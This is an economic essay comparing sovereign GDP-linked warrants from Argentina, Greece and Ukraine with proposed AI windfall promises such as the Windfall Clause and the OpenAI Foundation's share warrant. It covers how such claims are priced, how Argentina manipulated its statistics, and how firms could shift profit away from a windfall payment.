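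Greece paid nothing under its formula. Its nominal GDP stayed below €200 billion from 2014 to 2019, while the threshold was never less than €210 billion. ELSTAT's statistics page *SDDS for Greece* gives GDP of €62.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or about €250 billion a year, still short of the €266.47 billion required. Greece had already bought the warrants back in May 2025 (Bright 2026, *Hellenic Republic v Wilmington*).

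Ukraine made two small payments. The first, for 2019, was $40.75 million, or $12.58 for every $1,000 of notional, according to the Ministry of Finance's *First Payment on Ukraine’s GDP-linked Securities Determined*. The second, for 2021, followed in August 2024, and UBN's *Ukraine will restructure government derivatives tied to GDP growth rates* puts it at $70.5 million.

The government suspended further payments later that month. In *Payment on Ukraine's GDP-linked Securities* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Finance told holders that the $665 million for 2023 would fall due on 2 June 2025 but that the suspension remained in place. About $124 million of that sum was due on warrants that Ukraine had already bought back.

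| Warrant | Reference years paid for | Total paid | Limit in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2005–2008, 2010, 2011 | About $10 billion | 48% of notional over the whole term |
| Greece | None | Nothing | 1% of a shrinking notional each year |
| Ukraine | 2019, 2021 | About $111 million | 1% of GDP each year, for 2019–2023 only |

The timing of these payments weakens one of the main arguments for GDP warrants, that they cost money only when the issuer can afford it. Argentina pays on 15 December of the year after the reference year, so its payment for 2008 fell in December 2009, a year when the economy barely grew, and its payment for 2011 fell in 2012, another weak year. Ukraine pays even later, at the end of May two years after the reference year. Its payment for 2021 was due in May 2023, during a full-scale war, and holders agreed to wait until August 2024 in return for 7.75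 percent interest.

### The Windfall Clause by comparison

The Windfall Clause's brackets avoid the jump in payments that occurs under Argentina's rule. If a firm's profits rise one dollar above 1 percent of gross world product, it owes 20 cents more. Ukraine's growth bands work the same way, but Ukraine's rule also has a test on the size of the economy, which creates a jump.

Anthropic's plan to add shares to its Public Benefit Fund is closer to the Argentine design. At the first trigger price, its board could add shares worth around $42 billion, but just below that price it would add nothing. Because the board can decline to add shares, there is less pressure on the threshold, but the promise is also weaker.

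The clause also sets its thresholds better, by comparing a firm's profit with the size of the world economy in the same year, so nobody has to predict either. Argentina's negotiators had to forecast thirty years of growth, and Greece and Ukraine fixed minimum sizes for their economies in euros and dollars, which inflation would gradually make easier to reach.

Because the thresholds rise with the world economy, beneficiaries can receive less from the same profit as the economy grows. A firm that owes $209 billion on a profit of $2 trillion in a $100 trillion world economy would owe $17.5 billion in a $250 trillion one. O'Keefe and colleagues intended this, but someone who had lost a job to AI might not have shared in the growth.

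Like Ukraine's payment rule, the clause is sensitive to uneven years, because it treats each year's profit separately. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a firm that earns $1 trillion a year for two years owes $18 billion in total. A firm that earns nothing in the first year and $2 trillion in the second owes $209 billion. The clause as sketched would also ignore any heavy losses the second firm had made in earlier years while it built data centres.

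The public does better from the uneven firm, which pays more than eleven times as much as the other. But that firm could reasonably complain, as Ukraine did, that it was paying for a recovery and not for a windfall, and a promise that seems unfair to whoever made it is more likely to be renegotiated. Applying the brackets to average profit over several years, including losses, would remove most of the difference. In the two-year example, both firms would then owe $18 billion. The public would receive less from firms with uneven profits, and the low starting rates might have to rise to compensate.

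The clause has no cap either. A firm that earned 20 percent of gross world product would owe 6.8 percent of gross world product. In a world economy of $100 trillion, that is $6.8 trillion a year, more than the output of any country except the United States and China.

Such a firm could afford this more easily than Ukraine could afford its warrants. The payment would be about a third of its profit, and it would keep half of every additional dollar. A government does not own its country's GDP and can only tax it. If it collects 40 percent of output in tax, a warrant that pays holders 40 percent of growth above 4 percent takes all the extra revenue from that growth in the first year. (The government does keep the revenue from later years, if the growth lasts.)

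Whether the firm would be willing to pay is more doubtful, and of the three issuers, only Ukraine's experience is relevant. The first reference year without a cap was 2024, and any payment for that year would have been due in May 2026. Ukraine completed its exchange of the warrants in December 2025, according to its Ministry of Finance's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*, so no holder ever received an uncapped payment.

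A lifetime cap like Argentina's would suit a windfall promise poorly, because the public's share would stop growing just when the gains were largest. A limit on each year's payment, with any excess carried forward, would ease the burden in the worst year without reducing the total.

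## What the promise is worth when it is made

A payment rule sets what the promisor will owe in each possible future. To price the promise today, an investor also has to judge how likely each future is and how much to discount a payment that is uncertain and years away.

### Pricing a contingent claim

Analysts usually price GDP warrants with a Monte Carlo simulation. They start from a growth forecast, generate hundreds of random paths that vary around it about as much as growth has in the past, and apply the payment rule to each path. They then average the results to get the expected payment for each year and discount those payments to the present.

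Analysts need the whole spread of possible outcomes to value a warrant, because a single forecast can mislead. Suppose a warrant with a notional of $100 makes one payment, in five years, of $1 for each percentage point of growth above 3 percent. Five outcomes are equally likely: the economy shrinks by 4 percent, stagnates, or grows by 2, 4 or 7 percent. Average growth is 1.8 percent, and at that rate the warrant pays nothing. But it pays $1 if growth is 4 percent and $4 if growth is 7 percent, so the expected payment is $1.

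The table discounts that dollar one step at a time, with premiums chosen for illustration.

| Reason for the discount | Points added to the yearly rate | Total rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | $1.00 |
| Five years' wait (safe interest rate) | 4 | 4% | $0.82 |
| The government may default | 6 | 10% | $0.62 |
| The warrant is hard to sell | 2 | 12% | $0.57 |
| Risk and novelty | 10 | 22% | $0.37 |

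The last line is the further premium investors demand for holding an uncertain and unfamiliar claim. Here it lowers the price by about a third. If the payment were 20 years away, the same 10 points would lower the price by more than four-fifths, so this premium matters most for distant promises.

### What investors demanded

Researchers estimate that last premium by finding the extra discount rate that makes the warrant's simulated value match its market price.

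Ricci, Chamon and Costa (2008), in *Is There a Novelty Premium on New Financial Instruments?*, found that the premium on Argentina's warrants over its ordinary bonds fell by about 6 percentage points between December 2005 and July 2007. They interpreted the fall as a sign of a novelty premium that fades fairly quickly. This was encouraging for governments considering growth-linked debt, since only the first issues would be expensive.

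Igan and colleagues repeated the exercise with data up to 2020 and added Greece and Ukraine. For each month, they simulated 500 growth paths around professional forecasters' predictions. They measured the default premium by the cost of insuring the country's bonds against default, and illiquidity by the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the warrant. They attributed the rest of the discount to the warrant itself. In their 2018 simulation for Argentina, the warrant paid nothing the following year at the 20th, 40th and 60th percentiles and 1.86 at the 80th, so a minority of paths supplied all of the expected payment.

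Their estimates for Argentina's first two years agree with the earlier study. The leftover premium averaged 16.2 percentage points in 2005 and 8.9 in 2007, before rising to 16.4 in 2008 and 24.4 in 2010. The table gives their average for each country.

| Leftover premium, in percentage points | Argentina | Greece | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 9.4 | −0.2 | 6.1 |
| Next three years | 15.8 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
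| Whole period to 2020 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

None of the three premiums faded over the first five years, and the Greek one grew. Igan and colleagues concluded that the early fall in Argentina was a short-lived aberration and that much of the premium may be permanent. That seems right, but three warrants are a small sample. The leftover is also a crude measure, because it includes every error in the rest of the calculation.

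The estimated premium on Argentina's warrants was negative from 2013 to 2015 and again in 2019 and 2020, which would mean that investors paid more than the warrants were worth. In 2020 it was minus 30 points, when insurance against an Argentine default cost almost 99 points. A discount rate that high makes the simulated warrant worth very little, so any reasonable market price looks generous. Igan and colleagues also blame their assumption that the pandemic slump would last as long as earlier ones, whereas investors expected a quick rebound.

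Greece's warrants were hard to sell as well as risky. The gap between their buying and selling prices was equivalent to 2.1 points of yield, against 0.4 points for the country's ordinary ten-year bonds. In Ukraine the two gaps were closer, at 0.18 points for the warrants and 0.11 for ordinary bonds.

### Investors who distrust their own forecasts

Ordinary caution doesn't explain premiums of this size. Investors in rich countries hold many assets, and Ukraine's growth has little effect on how much they can spend. Mouabbi and colleagues estimated a premium of only 0.4 points for plain growth-indexed bonds.

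The economists Francisco Roch and Francisco Roldán proposed another explanation in 2021, and Igan and colleagues built on it. Roch and Roldán assume that investors have a best forecast but fear that the model behind it is wrong, so investors give bad outcomes more weight than the forecast does. This lowers a security's price more when a small forecasting error would cost its owner more. An ordinary bond from a growing country pays the same whether growth is 2 percent or 4 percent, but a warrant with a 3 percent threshold pays only in the second case.

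Igan and colleagues illustrate this with an economy that is not growing and a warrant that pays when growth passes 1 percent. Investors who trust their model demand a premium of 1.7 percentage points over an ordinary bond, while those who distrust it demand 7.1. When growth is already 3 percent, both groups demand 2 points. The pattern is more persuasive than the exact numbers, because the 7.1 rises to 21.3 when the warrant's payments are 10 percent more generous and to 13.5 when they are 10 percent less generous, and it is hard to see why both changes would raise it.

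If this explanation is right, part of the premium comes from the payment rule, and an issuer can avoid that part by choosing a different rule. Roch and Roldán found that the best design uses as few thresholds as possible and makes payments rise and fall linearly with output. This favours growth-indexed bonds over GDP warrants and counts against most windfall promises, which pay only above a threshold that nobody has reached.

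The explanation also predicts that investors will demand a higher premium on warrants in good times than in recessions, because payments are closer to the threshold. The evidence for this is thin. The leftover premium rose slightly with industrial production over 12-month periods (a correlation of 0.14), but the link was indistinguishable from zero over one and six months. Igan and colleagues acknowledge that their way of splitting the premiums could produce the pattern by itself, since the leftover premium must fall if the default premium jumps while the total stays the same.

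### The price of Argentina's warrants

In 2005, the market at first valued Argentina's GDP warrants at about $2 per $100 of notional and largely ignored them, according to Euromoney's *Argentine GDP warrants*. The article recommended them as one of the trades of 2006.

The price then rose quickly, and Euromoney's *Argentina debt exchange warrants pay dividends for investors* gives two reasons that have little to do with growth. When the warrants were separated from the new bonds, many bondholders sold the warrants at about the same time, which pushed the price down. Later, investors became less worried about Argentine debt in general, so they discounted the warrants' payments at a lower rate.

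Even after that rise, some analysts thought the price was too low. LatinFinance's *Lehman Warms to Argentina Warrants* reports that the investment bank Lehman Brothers valued the dollar warrants at $16.85 and the euro ones at $14.50. Both traded at nearly half off those values, so the dollar warrants cost a little under $9. Lehman's estimate already included the cost of insuring against default plus another 2.5 points for risk. The bank expected the dollar warrants to pay $8.94 by December 2010. The last payment in that forecast depended on growth in 2009, a year for which Argentina owed nothing.

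Buyers who held on still did very well. Argentina has paid about $10 billion, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of the notional issued in 2005. Someone who paid 2 cents would have earned about 32 percent a year even if all 16 cents had arrived in December 2012, and most holders received part of it sooner. Many of the creditors who had taken the original loss had sold by then, so much of the gain went to people who had given Argentina no debt relief.

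### Little credit now, a large bill later

At 2 cents, the whole 2005 issue was worth about $1.2 billion, which is roughly the amount of debt relief that Argentina could expect to buy with it. The warrants went on to cost about eight times as much. (The comparison is rough, because some of the $10 billion went to holders of the 2010 warrants, and a few creditors in 2005 probably valued the promise at more than the market did.)

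Part of the difference was luck, because Argentina's economy grew faster than the base case assumed. But even an issuer with a perfect forecast would lose money on average, because investors pay less for the warrant than they expect to receive from it. In the worked example, the government gets 37 cents' worth of goodwill for a promise with an expected cost of $1. If the economy grows by 7 percent, it has to pay $4, nearly eleven times what it got. By then the officials who benefited from the goodwill have often left, and their successors have to pay.

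This regret problem is worse for the Windfall Clause because the payments are larger and further off. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, signing has an expected cost to the firm of nearly $1.1 billion, discounted at the usual 10 percent. Suppose the public adds another 10 points to that rate, somewhat less than the premium investors charged on Argentina's warrants in the first five years. The public would then value the promise at about $17 million. The firm would get credit for less than 2 percent of what it thinks it is giving away, and decades later its managers might have to pay out $488 billion a year.

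A simple payment rule would narrow the gap by lowering the part of the premium that comes from distrust of the forecast. The promisor could also narrow it by paying something early, as the clause's 1 percent bracket would do, so that the beneficiaries are not relying entirely on events 40 years away.

### Pricing the OpenAI Foundation's warrant

The OpenAI Foundation's right to more shares is the only AI promise with a published value. The Foundation received this right in October 2025, in the restructuring that ended its claim to profits above a cap on investors' returns.

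OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a warrant that will give the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price of OpenAI Group, the operating company, rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI did not announce how many shares this could be.

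A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years is 16.6 percent a year. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's ordinary stake of 26 percent was worth about $130 billion, which put the whole company at about $500 billion. If the company issued no new shares, the warrant would start to pay at a valuation of about $5 trillion. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* gives a valuation of $852 billion in 2026, but the company is not proportionally closer to the trigger. The trigger depends on the share price, and money from new investors raises the company's value without raising the price of each share.

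OpenAI's descriptions leave it somewhat unclear when the test applies. The passage on expiry implies a single test in late 2040. But Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in the announcement *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation gains ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone". The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the original plan, describes a tenfold rise within 15 years. The difference could be worth a great deal to the Foundation. If the share price rose fifteenfold by 2035 and then halved, the Foundation would receive nothing under a single test at the end, even though the price had passed the tenfold mark.

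The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 lists its ordinary shares at about $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025 and its rights to further shares at about $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These rights aren't labelled as a warrant in the reported figures, but the warrant is the only such right that OpenAI has described.

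#### What $26.8 billion must assume

The warrant has no market price, so somebody had to calculate the figure, probably with an option formula. The best-known one, Black-Scholes, uses the current share price, the price at which the warrant starts to pay, the time left, a safe interest rate and the volatility, which is the typical size of a year's price movement. The value of the ordinary stake at the end of 2025 implies a company worth about $540 billion, so the share price still had to multiply by 9.3 to reach the trigger.

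The table applies the formula with an interest rate of 4 percent and no dividends, and ignores the dilution from issuing the extra shares. Each row shows how large a block of shares the warrant would have to cover to be worth $26.8 billion, and what the Foundation would gain if the share price in 2040 were twenty times its level at closing.

| Assumed volatility | Value of a warrant over $100 of shares | Shares the warrant must cover | Gain if the price rises twentyfold |
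|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $8 | $326 billion (60% of the company) | $3.0 trillion |
| 40% | $21 | $126 billion (23%) | $1.2 trillion |
| 60% | $51 | $52 billion (10%) | $0.5 trillion |

The same $26.8 billion is therefore consistent with promises that differ sixfold in size. The first row is hard to believe because the other owners would have had to agree to an enormous transfer, so the valuation probably assumed larger price swings. Without knowing the number of shares or the volatility, outsiders can't tell a small claim on a very uncertain company from a large claim on a steadier one.

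Nearly all of the value comes from extreme outcomes. In each row, the formula puts about 3 percent weight on the share price being above the trigger at expiry. The real chance is higher, because the formula assumes that shares earn no more on average than safe bonds. Still, the warrant may well expire worthless, and a charity that spent against the $26.8 billion would be taking a large risk.

The terms do avoid the jump in Argentina's rule. Because the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds the trigger, the gain would start small just above a tenfold rise and grow from there. A dispute over a small difference in the share price would therefore involve little money.

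OpenAI may already be recording the promise as a cost. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that the company's audited accounts for 2025 include a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of convertible interests and a "warrant liability". Zitron does not say whose warrant this was. If it was the Foundation's, shareholders can see part of the cost growing from year to year, which should make a large payment in 2040 less of a shock.

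Not For Private Gain also raised the worry that the trigger gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an OpenAI model on safety grounds, but the Foundation could lose its extra shares if the delay is long. Its ordinary stake creates a similar temptation, and the warrant's deadline adds to it.

### Who might value the claim above its market price

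A market price reflects the needs of the investors who set it, and people who lose income to AI have different needs. Mouabbi and colleagues write the price of a growth-linked claim as the sum of two parts:

> Price = price of a safe claim with the same expected payment + an adjustment for when the payment arrives

The adjustment is a covariance that measures whether the claim tends to pay when its owner most values an extra dollar. For most investors, the covariance is negative for growth-linked debt and for shares, because both do well when investors are already prosperous. Miyajima priced GDP warrants separately for domestic and foreign investors. An Argentine warrant is poor insurance for someone in Buenos Aires because it pays when the local economy is booming and her own job is probably safe.

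A claim on AI profits could be worth more than its expected payment to a worker whom AI might replace. A claim with a 10 percent chance of paying $100, in a future where AI firms become enormously valuable, has an expected payment of $10. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled, and twice as much to someone whose income has halved. Ignoring the delay before payment, an investor whose income would double in that future would value the claim at $5, while a worker whose income would halve would value it at $20.

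The best economic argument for a windfall promise is that an AI firm could give the claim to people who value it at more than its average payment, while its shareholders would give up dollars that matter less to them. Argentina gave its warrants to people who valued them at less than the average payment.

The argument depends on the claim paying in the same futures in which the worker loses income, and OpenAI's share price is a poor guide to whether it will. Jobs could disappear while competition passes most of the gains from AI to customers, or while another firm earns them. If the worker has only a 20 percent chance of losing half her income in the futures where the claim pays, and her income is otherwise unchanged, the claim is worth $12 to her instead of $20. The shares might also come too late to help, since someone who loses a job in 2030 can't pay rent with shares that might arrive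 in 2040.

The promise is worth even less to people who distrust the forecast. The worst outcome for a worker is to lose her income while the promise pays nothing, and a cautious person would give that outcome extra weight, as bond investors seem to. The people who most need the insurance may therefore have little faith in it.

The money would also have to reach displaced workers, and the Foundation has not promised them anything from the warrant. Taylor announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which means technical work to limit the risks of AI. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Workers might benefit from a new medical treatment, but so would people who had kept their jobs, so the warrant does little to insure workers against job loss.

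## Who produces the figures: manipulated statistics and profits

Anyone who prices a warrant has to trust the figures that will be used to calculate its payments. Argentina's warrants define GDP as whatever INDEC, the national statistics institute, publishes. Picken also quotes a term that makes the economy ministry's calculations binding on every holder unless the ministry acts in bad faith, commits wilful misconduct or makes an obvious error. Holders were therefore entitled to payments based on the published figure, whether or not it was accurate. Less than two years after issuing the first warrants, the government took control of INDEC.

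### The takeover of INDEC

Inflation in Argentina passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government fired the people who calculated the consumer price index, according to *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo 2013). GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reported that Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the index, says she lost her job for refusing to manipulate the data. Official inflation stayed below 9.7 percent that year, while surveys of expected inflation reached 30 percent.

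Private economists began collecting prices themselves. In February 2011 several of them received letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they kept publishing. Alberto Cavallo, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was harder to stop because his software collected prices remotely from supermarket websites.

He collected online prices every day from October 2007 to March 2011 in five Latin American countries and, where he could, combined them using each country's official weights. In Chile, online prices rose by an average of 3.0 percent a year, against 3.2 percent in the matching official index. In Venezuela, the figures were 27.4 and 29.4 percent. The two measures were also close in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, online prices rose by 20.1 percent a year, while the official index rose by 8.4 percent.

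Cavallo looked for an innocent explanation for the gap. He compared the official index with online prices from a second Argentine supermarket with richer customers, then with prices for only the goods under government price controls, and then with prices for the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011, the price of that basket had risen 91 percent online and 31 percent in the official figures. One-third of the online inflation rate matched the official index best. This suggested to him that officials were changing the final number, a step only a handful of people would see, rather than thousands of individual prices.

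*Tampering with inflation data* (Miranda Zanetti, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2019) found that official inflation figures from 2006 to 2015 also failed a test based on Benford's law, a pattern in the leading digits of many natural sets of numbers. This is weaker evidence, because inflation rates fall in a narrow range and even accurate figures could fail the test.

### Two estimates of the missing growth

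A statistician who understates inflation overstates real growth. Cavallo adjusted official nominal GDP for inflation using his online price data and found real growth of 0.5 percent in the year to March 2011, against an official rate of about 10 percent. He called his estimate a lower bound, probably correctly, because supermarket prices don't represent the prices of everything an economy produces.

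Coremberg (2014), in *Measuring Argentina's GDP Growth*, rebuilt the output figures industry by industry, using INDEC's methods from before the takeover. His series stays close to the official one from 1993 to 2007, but shows growth of 15.9 percent between 2007 and 2012, against 29.4 percent in the official figures. He attributes the gap to INDEC abandoning its old methods, not to false consumer prices. Coremberg (2017), in *Argentina Was Not the Productivity and Economic Growth Champion of Latin America*, reported that revised statistics from the next government supported his finding. His estimate of output is better than the original official one, and it implies that INDEC's problem had spread well beyond the price index.

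The IMF reached a similar view in July 2011, when it found that Argentina had broken its duty to supply accurate data on inflation and GDP. It censured the country on 1 February 2013. MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013) described this as the first such censure of any country, under a procedure that could end in expulsion. Argentina published a new GDP series in 2014, under threat of losing access to IMF loans, but the inflation figures took longer. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure on 9 November 2016, almost a year after a new president took office, and its managing director credited the new administration.

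### What the false figures saved and cost

In 2008 nearly half of Argentina's public debt was indexed to official inflation, according to La Nación's *Casi no hay datos del Indec sin manipular por la intervención*. The newspaper quoted the economist Ramiro Castiñeira, of the consultancy Econométrica, who estimated that understating inflation by 5 points saved the government about $3.8 billion a year. That implies about $76 billion of indexed debt. If the gap was closer to the 12 points in Cavallo's data, the saving on the same debt would be about $9 billion a year.

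Overstating growth, by contrast, increased what the government owed on its warrants. Castiñeira thought INDEC had overstated 2007 growth by about half a point, which would add $40 million to a warrant payment that another analyst put at $1,395 million. So in the first year the government saved almost a hundred dollars on its indexed debt for each extra dollar it owed on its warrants.

One feature of the warrants makes the overpayment slightly smaller. Argentina pays a share of P × (Y − B), the deflator times the gap between real GDP and the base case. P × Y is simply nominal GDP, so:

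> P × (Y − B) = nominal GDP − P × B

Suppose the statisticians measure nominal GDP correctly but set the deflator, P, too low. Measured real output rises, which increases the payment, but the formula then values the excess over base-case real output, B, at prices that are too low, which reduces the payment. The first effect is always larger when output is above the base case, because the excess in current prices is nominal GDP minus P × B, and P × B falls while nominal GDP doesn't change.

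In 2007 official output was about 17 percent above the base case. At that level, the low deflator cancels only about a seventh of the overpayment. Half a point of false growth adds about $41 million with the low deflator, close to Castiñeira's estimate, compared with about $48 million with true prices.

The offset also depends on nominal GDP being right. If Coremberg is correct that INDEC counted output that did not exist, nominal GDP was also too high and the deflator does not offset the error. Output in 2012 was about 29 percent above the base case on the official growth figures and about 15 percent above it on Coremberg's, so the official gap, which determines the payment, was nearly twice his. (Argentina owed nothing for 2012 because growth was too slow, but the payment for 2011 rested on a similar gap.) His estimate of growth over the five years is also slightly below the base case's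 17.5 percent, so some of the years for which Argentina paid might have failed the growth test.

In 2013, Alfonso Prat-Gay, an opposition lawmaker and former central bank president, accused the government of paying more than $1 billion on the warrants that it did not owe (MercoPress, *Lawmakers accuse Cristina Fernandez before a federal court of falsifying stats*, 2013). He had a political reason to choose a large number, but his estimate may be too low. About $7 billion of the $10 billion that Argentina paid was for 2008, 2010 and 2011, all after the takeover. If the false figures had inflated those payments by only a quarter, the excess would have been $1.4 billion.

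### Why the government did it

Argentina overstated its growth and so paid foreign creditors extra on its warrants, although a finance ministry that thought only about the warrants would have understated it. The savings on indexed debt were much larger than the extra payments, so a ministry looking at all its debts together would have accepted the trade.

Cavallo doubts that even this was the motive. Low inflation forecasts also let the government budget for less tax revenue than it expected and avoid sharing the surplus with the provinces, but he considers all these gains negligible next to the damage from the manipulation. He thinks officials were probably trying to hide a rise in prices that they thought was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit that they had lied. The false price data also made poverty look lower. The official poverty rate in early 2011 was 9.9 percent,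 compared with 25.9 percent when calculated using his online prices.

The treatment of the deflator supports him. After 2007 it rose much faster than the consumer price index, which it had previously followed closely. Officials seem to have been more honest about the deflator because the public and the press rarely look at it. If it had risen as slowly as the consumer index, reported growth would also have exceeded 10 percent for several years, which nobody would have believed. The government raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, in line with Cavallo's estimate of inflation rather than its own.

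The Argentine record therefore supports the idea that a government falsifies statistics for political reasons and to help its budget as a whole, and that any single security matters little to the decision. Creditors can't rely on that, because a large enough payment can be a motive by itself. When INDEC changed its base year in 2014 and growth for 2013 came out just short of the threshold, holders of the euro warrants accused Argentina of bad faith. Picken found in their favour on other grounds and declined to rule on the accusation, partly because it was such a serious charge to make against a state.

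### Oil prices and Venezuela's missed payment

Linking payments to a number that the issuer doesn't produce could help it avoid suspicion, but doesn't always prevent disputes. Venezuela's oil-linked obligations of 1990 led to a default over the figures, even though its government doesn't set the world price of oil.

The contract used the average price of Venezuela's own oil exports, and the state oil company, PDVSA, had those data. GlobalMarkets' *S&P lowers Venezuela's Currency Ratings* (2005) reproduces the rating agency Standard & Poor's statement declaring a selective default on 18 January 2005. Venezuela had missed a payment due the previous October, which the government at first put at about $35 million. The government blamed difficulty verifying the amount and identifying who held the obligations. The finance minister blamed PDVSA for not supplying the data, according to *Venezuela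 says no payment is due on oil warrants* (2005), a post on The Devil's Excrement, a blog about Venezuela.

Ten days later the finance ministry announced that it owed nothing. It argued that S&P and others had used the average export price without subtracting shipping and insurance. On 18 February the outside accounting firm responsible for the calculation under the contract delivered its report. According to GlobalMarkets' *S&P to raise Venezuela's rating once payment obligations are met* (2005), the firm calculated a reference price of $28.4671, against a strike price (the level at which payments begin) of $28.4539. Venezuela owed 1.32 cents on each obligation, or about $350,000 in total, plus interest.

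The estimate fell by 99 percent, although nobody disagreed about the world price of oil. The original $35 million is about $1.32 per obligation, so a difference of roughly $1.30 in the price of a $28 barrel explains the entire drop. Shipping and insurance could plausibly account for that difference.

Small differences in definition matter a great deal when the oil price is close to the trigger, which is also when the two sides have most reason to argue. The issuer's control over an exchange rate is another weak point, as buyers of Mexico's oil bonds had learned. Still, Venezuela's dispute lasted about four months and ended with a calculation that S&P accepted, whereas Argentina's false statistics lasted almost nine years. Venezuela's dispute was resolved sooner because there was an independent calculator and many outsiders could estimate the oil price themselves.

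### Where an AI firm could move its profit

A firm that signs the Windfall Clause would calculate the profit on which it owes money. Outside auditors would check that the accounts follow the rules, but the rules leave room for choice. Under the 2020 brackets, a group of companies that earns $2 trillion in a world economy of $100 trillion would owe $209 billion.

#### Choosing which company signs

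Companies in the same group charge each other transfer prices for patents, software and services, and multinational firms have long used these prices to move profit into low-tax countries. Suppose only the subsidiary that develops the AI has signed, and a sister company that owns the patents charges it $1.5 trillion a year to use them. The subsidiary's profit falls to $500 billion and it owes $4 billion, although the group is as rich as before.

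Splitting up the group works almost as well. If four separate companies with the same owners each earned $500 billion, they would owe $16 billion in total even if all four had signed, because none would reach the 20 percent bracket.

Applying the clause to the whole group's profit would address transfer pricing, because consolidated accounts cancel out what subsidiaries charge one another. The clause would also have to combine the profits of companies under common ownership. These rules would solve most of the problem for a firm like Anthropic, where nearly all the business is AI. The problem is harder for Alphabet, whose AI models also improve its search engine and advertising. If the promise covered only profit from AI, Alphabet would have to decide how much of a search advertisement's revenue to attribute to the model.

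#### Computing deals

Consolidated accounts don't help when the other company is only a part-owner. AI developers buy large amounts of computing power from cloud companies that also own shares in them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and also supply it.

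If a developer in the 20 percent bracket paid its cloud supplier $100 billion more than the market price, its windfall payment would fall by $20 billion. The developer's other owners would normally object, because they would bear most of the remaining $80 billion. But the supplier could repay them, for example by buying new shares at a generous price. The two sides would then share the $20 billion that the public had lost. An auditor would struggle to prove that the computing was overpriced when no other buyer needed so much of it.

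#### Research and equipment

American accounting rules treat most research as a cost in the year the firm pays for it. A developer in the 20 percent bracket that spends an extra $100 billion on training models therefore owes $20 billion less that year. The spending may be honest, and the research may produce larger profits later. But a firm racing its competitors always has something more to spend money on, so it could keep postponing the windfall.

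Firms also choose how fast to write off their equipment. In January 2025 Meta began to spread the cost of most of its servers over five and a half years instead of five, which it expected to reduce its 2025 costs by about $2.9 billion. In the same month Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, because AI was making equipment obsolete faster. Both decisions were legal, and they moved reported profit in opposite directions. Revaluations can move reported profit further, as they did in OpenAI's accounts for 2025.

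#### Would a firm want to?

The Argentine lesson applies well to companies. A listed company wants to report high profits because its share price and its managers' pay depend on them. Even in the 20 percent bracket, its shareholders keep 80 cents of each extra dollar, so hiding the dollar would hurt them more than paying. The company is instead tempted to move the profit to another entity that the same shareholders own, as in the patent example. Private firms have weaker reasons to report high profits, since their owners can see the real figures without publishing them.

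A film studio can sign a contract to share a film's net profit, yet define net profit so that even a successful film has none. The humorist Art Buchwald sued Paramount for a share of the net profit of *Coming to America* (1988), which he said was based on his idea. Paramount replied that the film had brought in $288 million but made no net profit under the contract, which let the studio first subtract its own fees, overheads and interest. In 1990 a California court found parts of the contract's definition of net profit unconscionable. Experienced actors and directors avoid the problem by asking for a share of gross revenue instead.

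### Profit, revenue or market value

A windfall promise could also be tied to revenue, which outsiders can check against what customers paid and which doesn't depend on costs. But a developer that sells its model through a cloud company may be able to record either the customer's whole payment or only the share it keeps. Investors can also inflate revenue by giving a developer money that it then spends with them.

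The larger problem is that revenue doesn't measure a windfall. A firm with $500 billion of revenue and $490 billion of costs could hardly afford to pay 5 percent of its revenue, while a firm with the same revenue and $100 billion of costs could easily afford it.

Market value is the hardest of the three for managers to understate, as O'Keefe and colleagues argued. But a company can lower it, without making its owners poorer, by paying out cash or spinning off a division to its existing shareholders. Stock option contracts normally adjust for such events, and a windfall promise could copy their wording. A private company's market value comes from its last funding round, where the company negotiates it with a few investors.

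| Base | Who produces the figure | How a firm could lower it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | The firm's accountants, checked by an auditor | Payments to affiliates, more research, a narrow choice of signatory | May stay near zero for years while the firm invests |
| Revenue | The firm's accountants, checked by an auditor | Selling through a reseller and recording only its own share | Ignores whether the firm can afford to pay |
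| Market value | Traders, or the investors in the last funding round | Spin-offs and cash payouts | The firm may owe money before it earns any |

A promise could combine two of these, with the firm owing either the bracketed share of group profit or a small percentage of revenue above a high floor, whichever was larger. At 1 percent of revenue above $100 billion, a firm that sold $1 trillion and reported no profit would still owe $9 billion. The beneficiaries would also need the right to appoint their own accountant to examine deals with part-owners, much as Venezuela's creditors relied on an outside firm to work out the oil price.

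### When the promise comes from a state

A government that promised its citizens a share of AI-driven growth would depend on its own statisticians, as Argentina did. On 1 August 2025 President Trump ordered the firing of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said without evidence that the figures were rigged. The commissioner has a four-year term and doesn't take part in calculating the monthly estimates.

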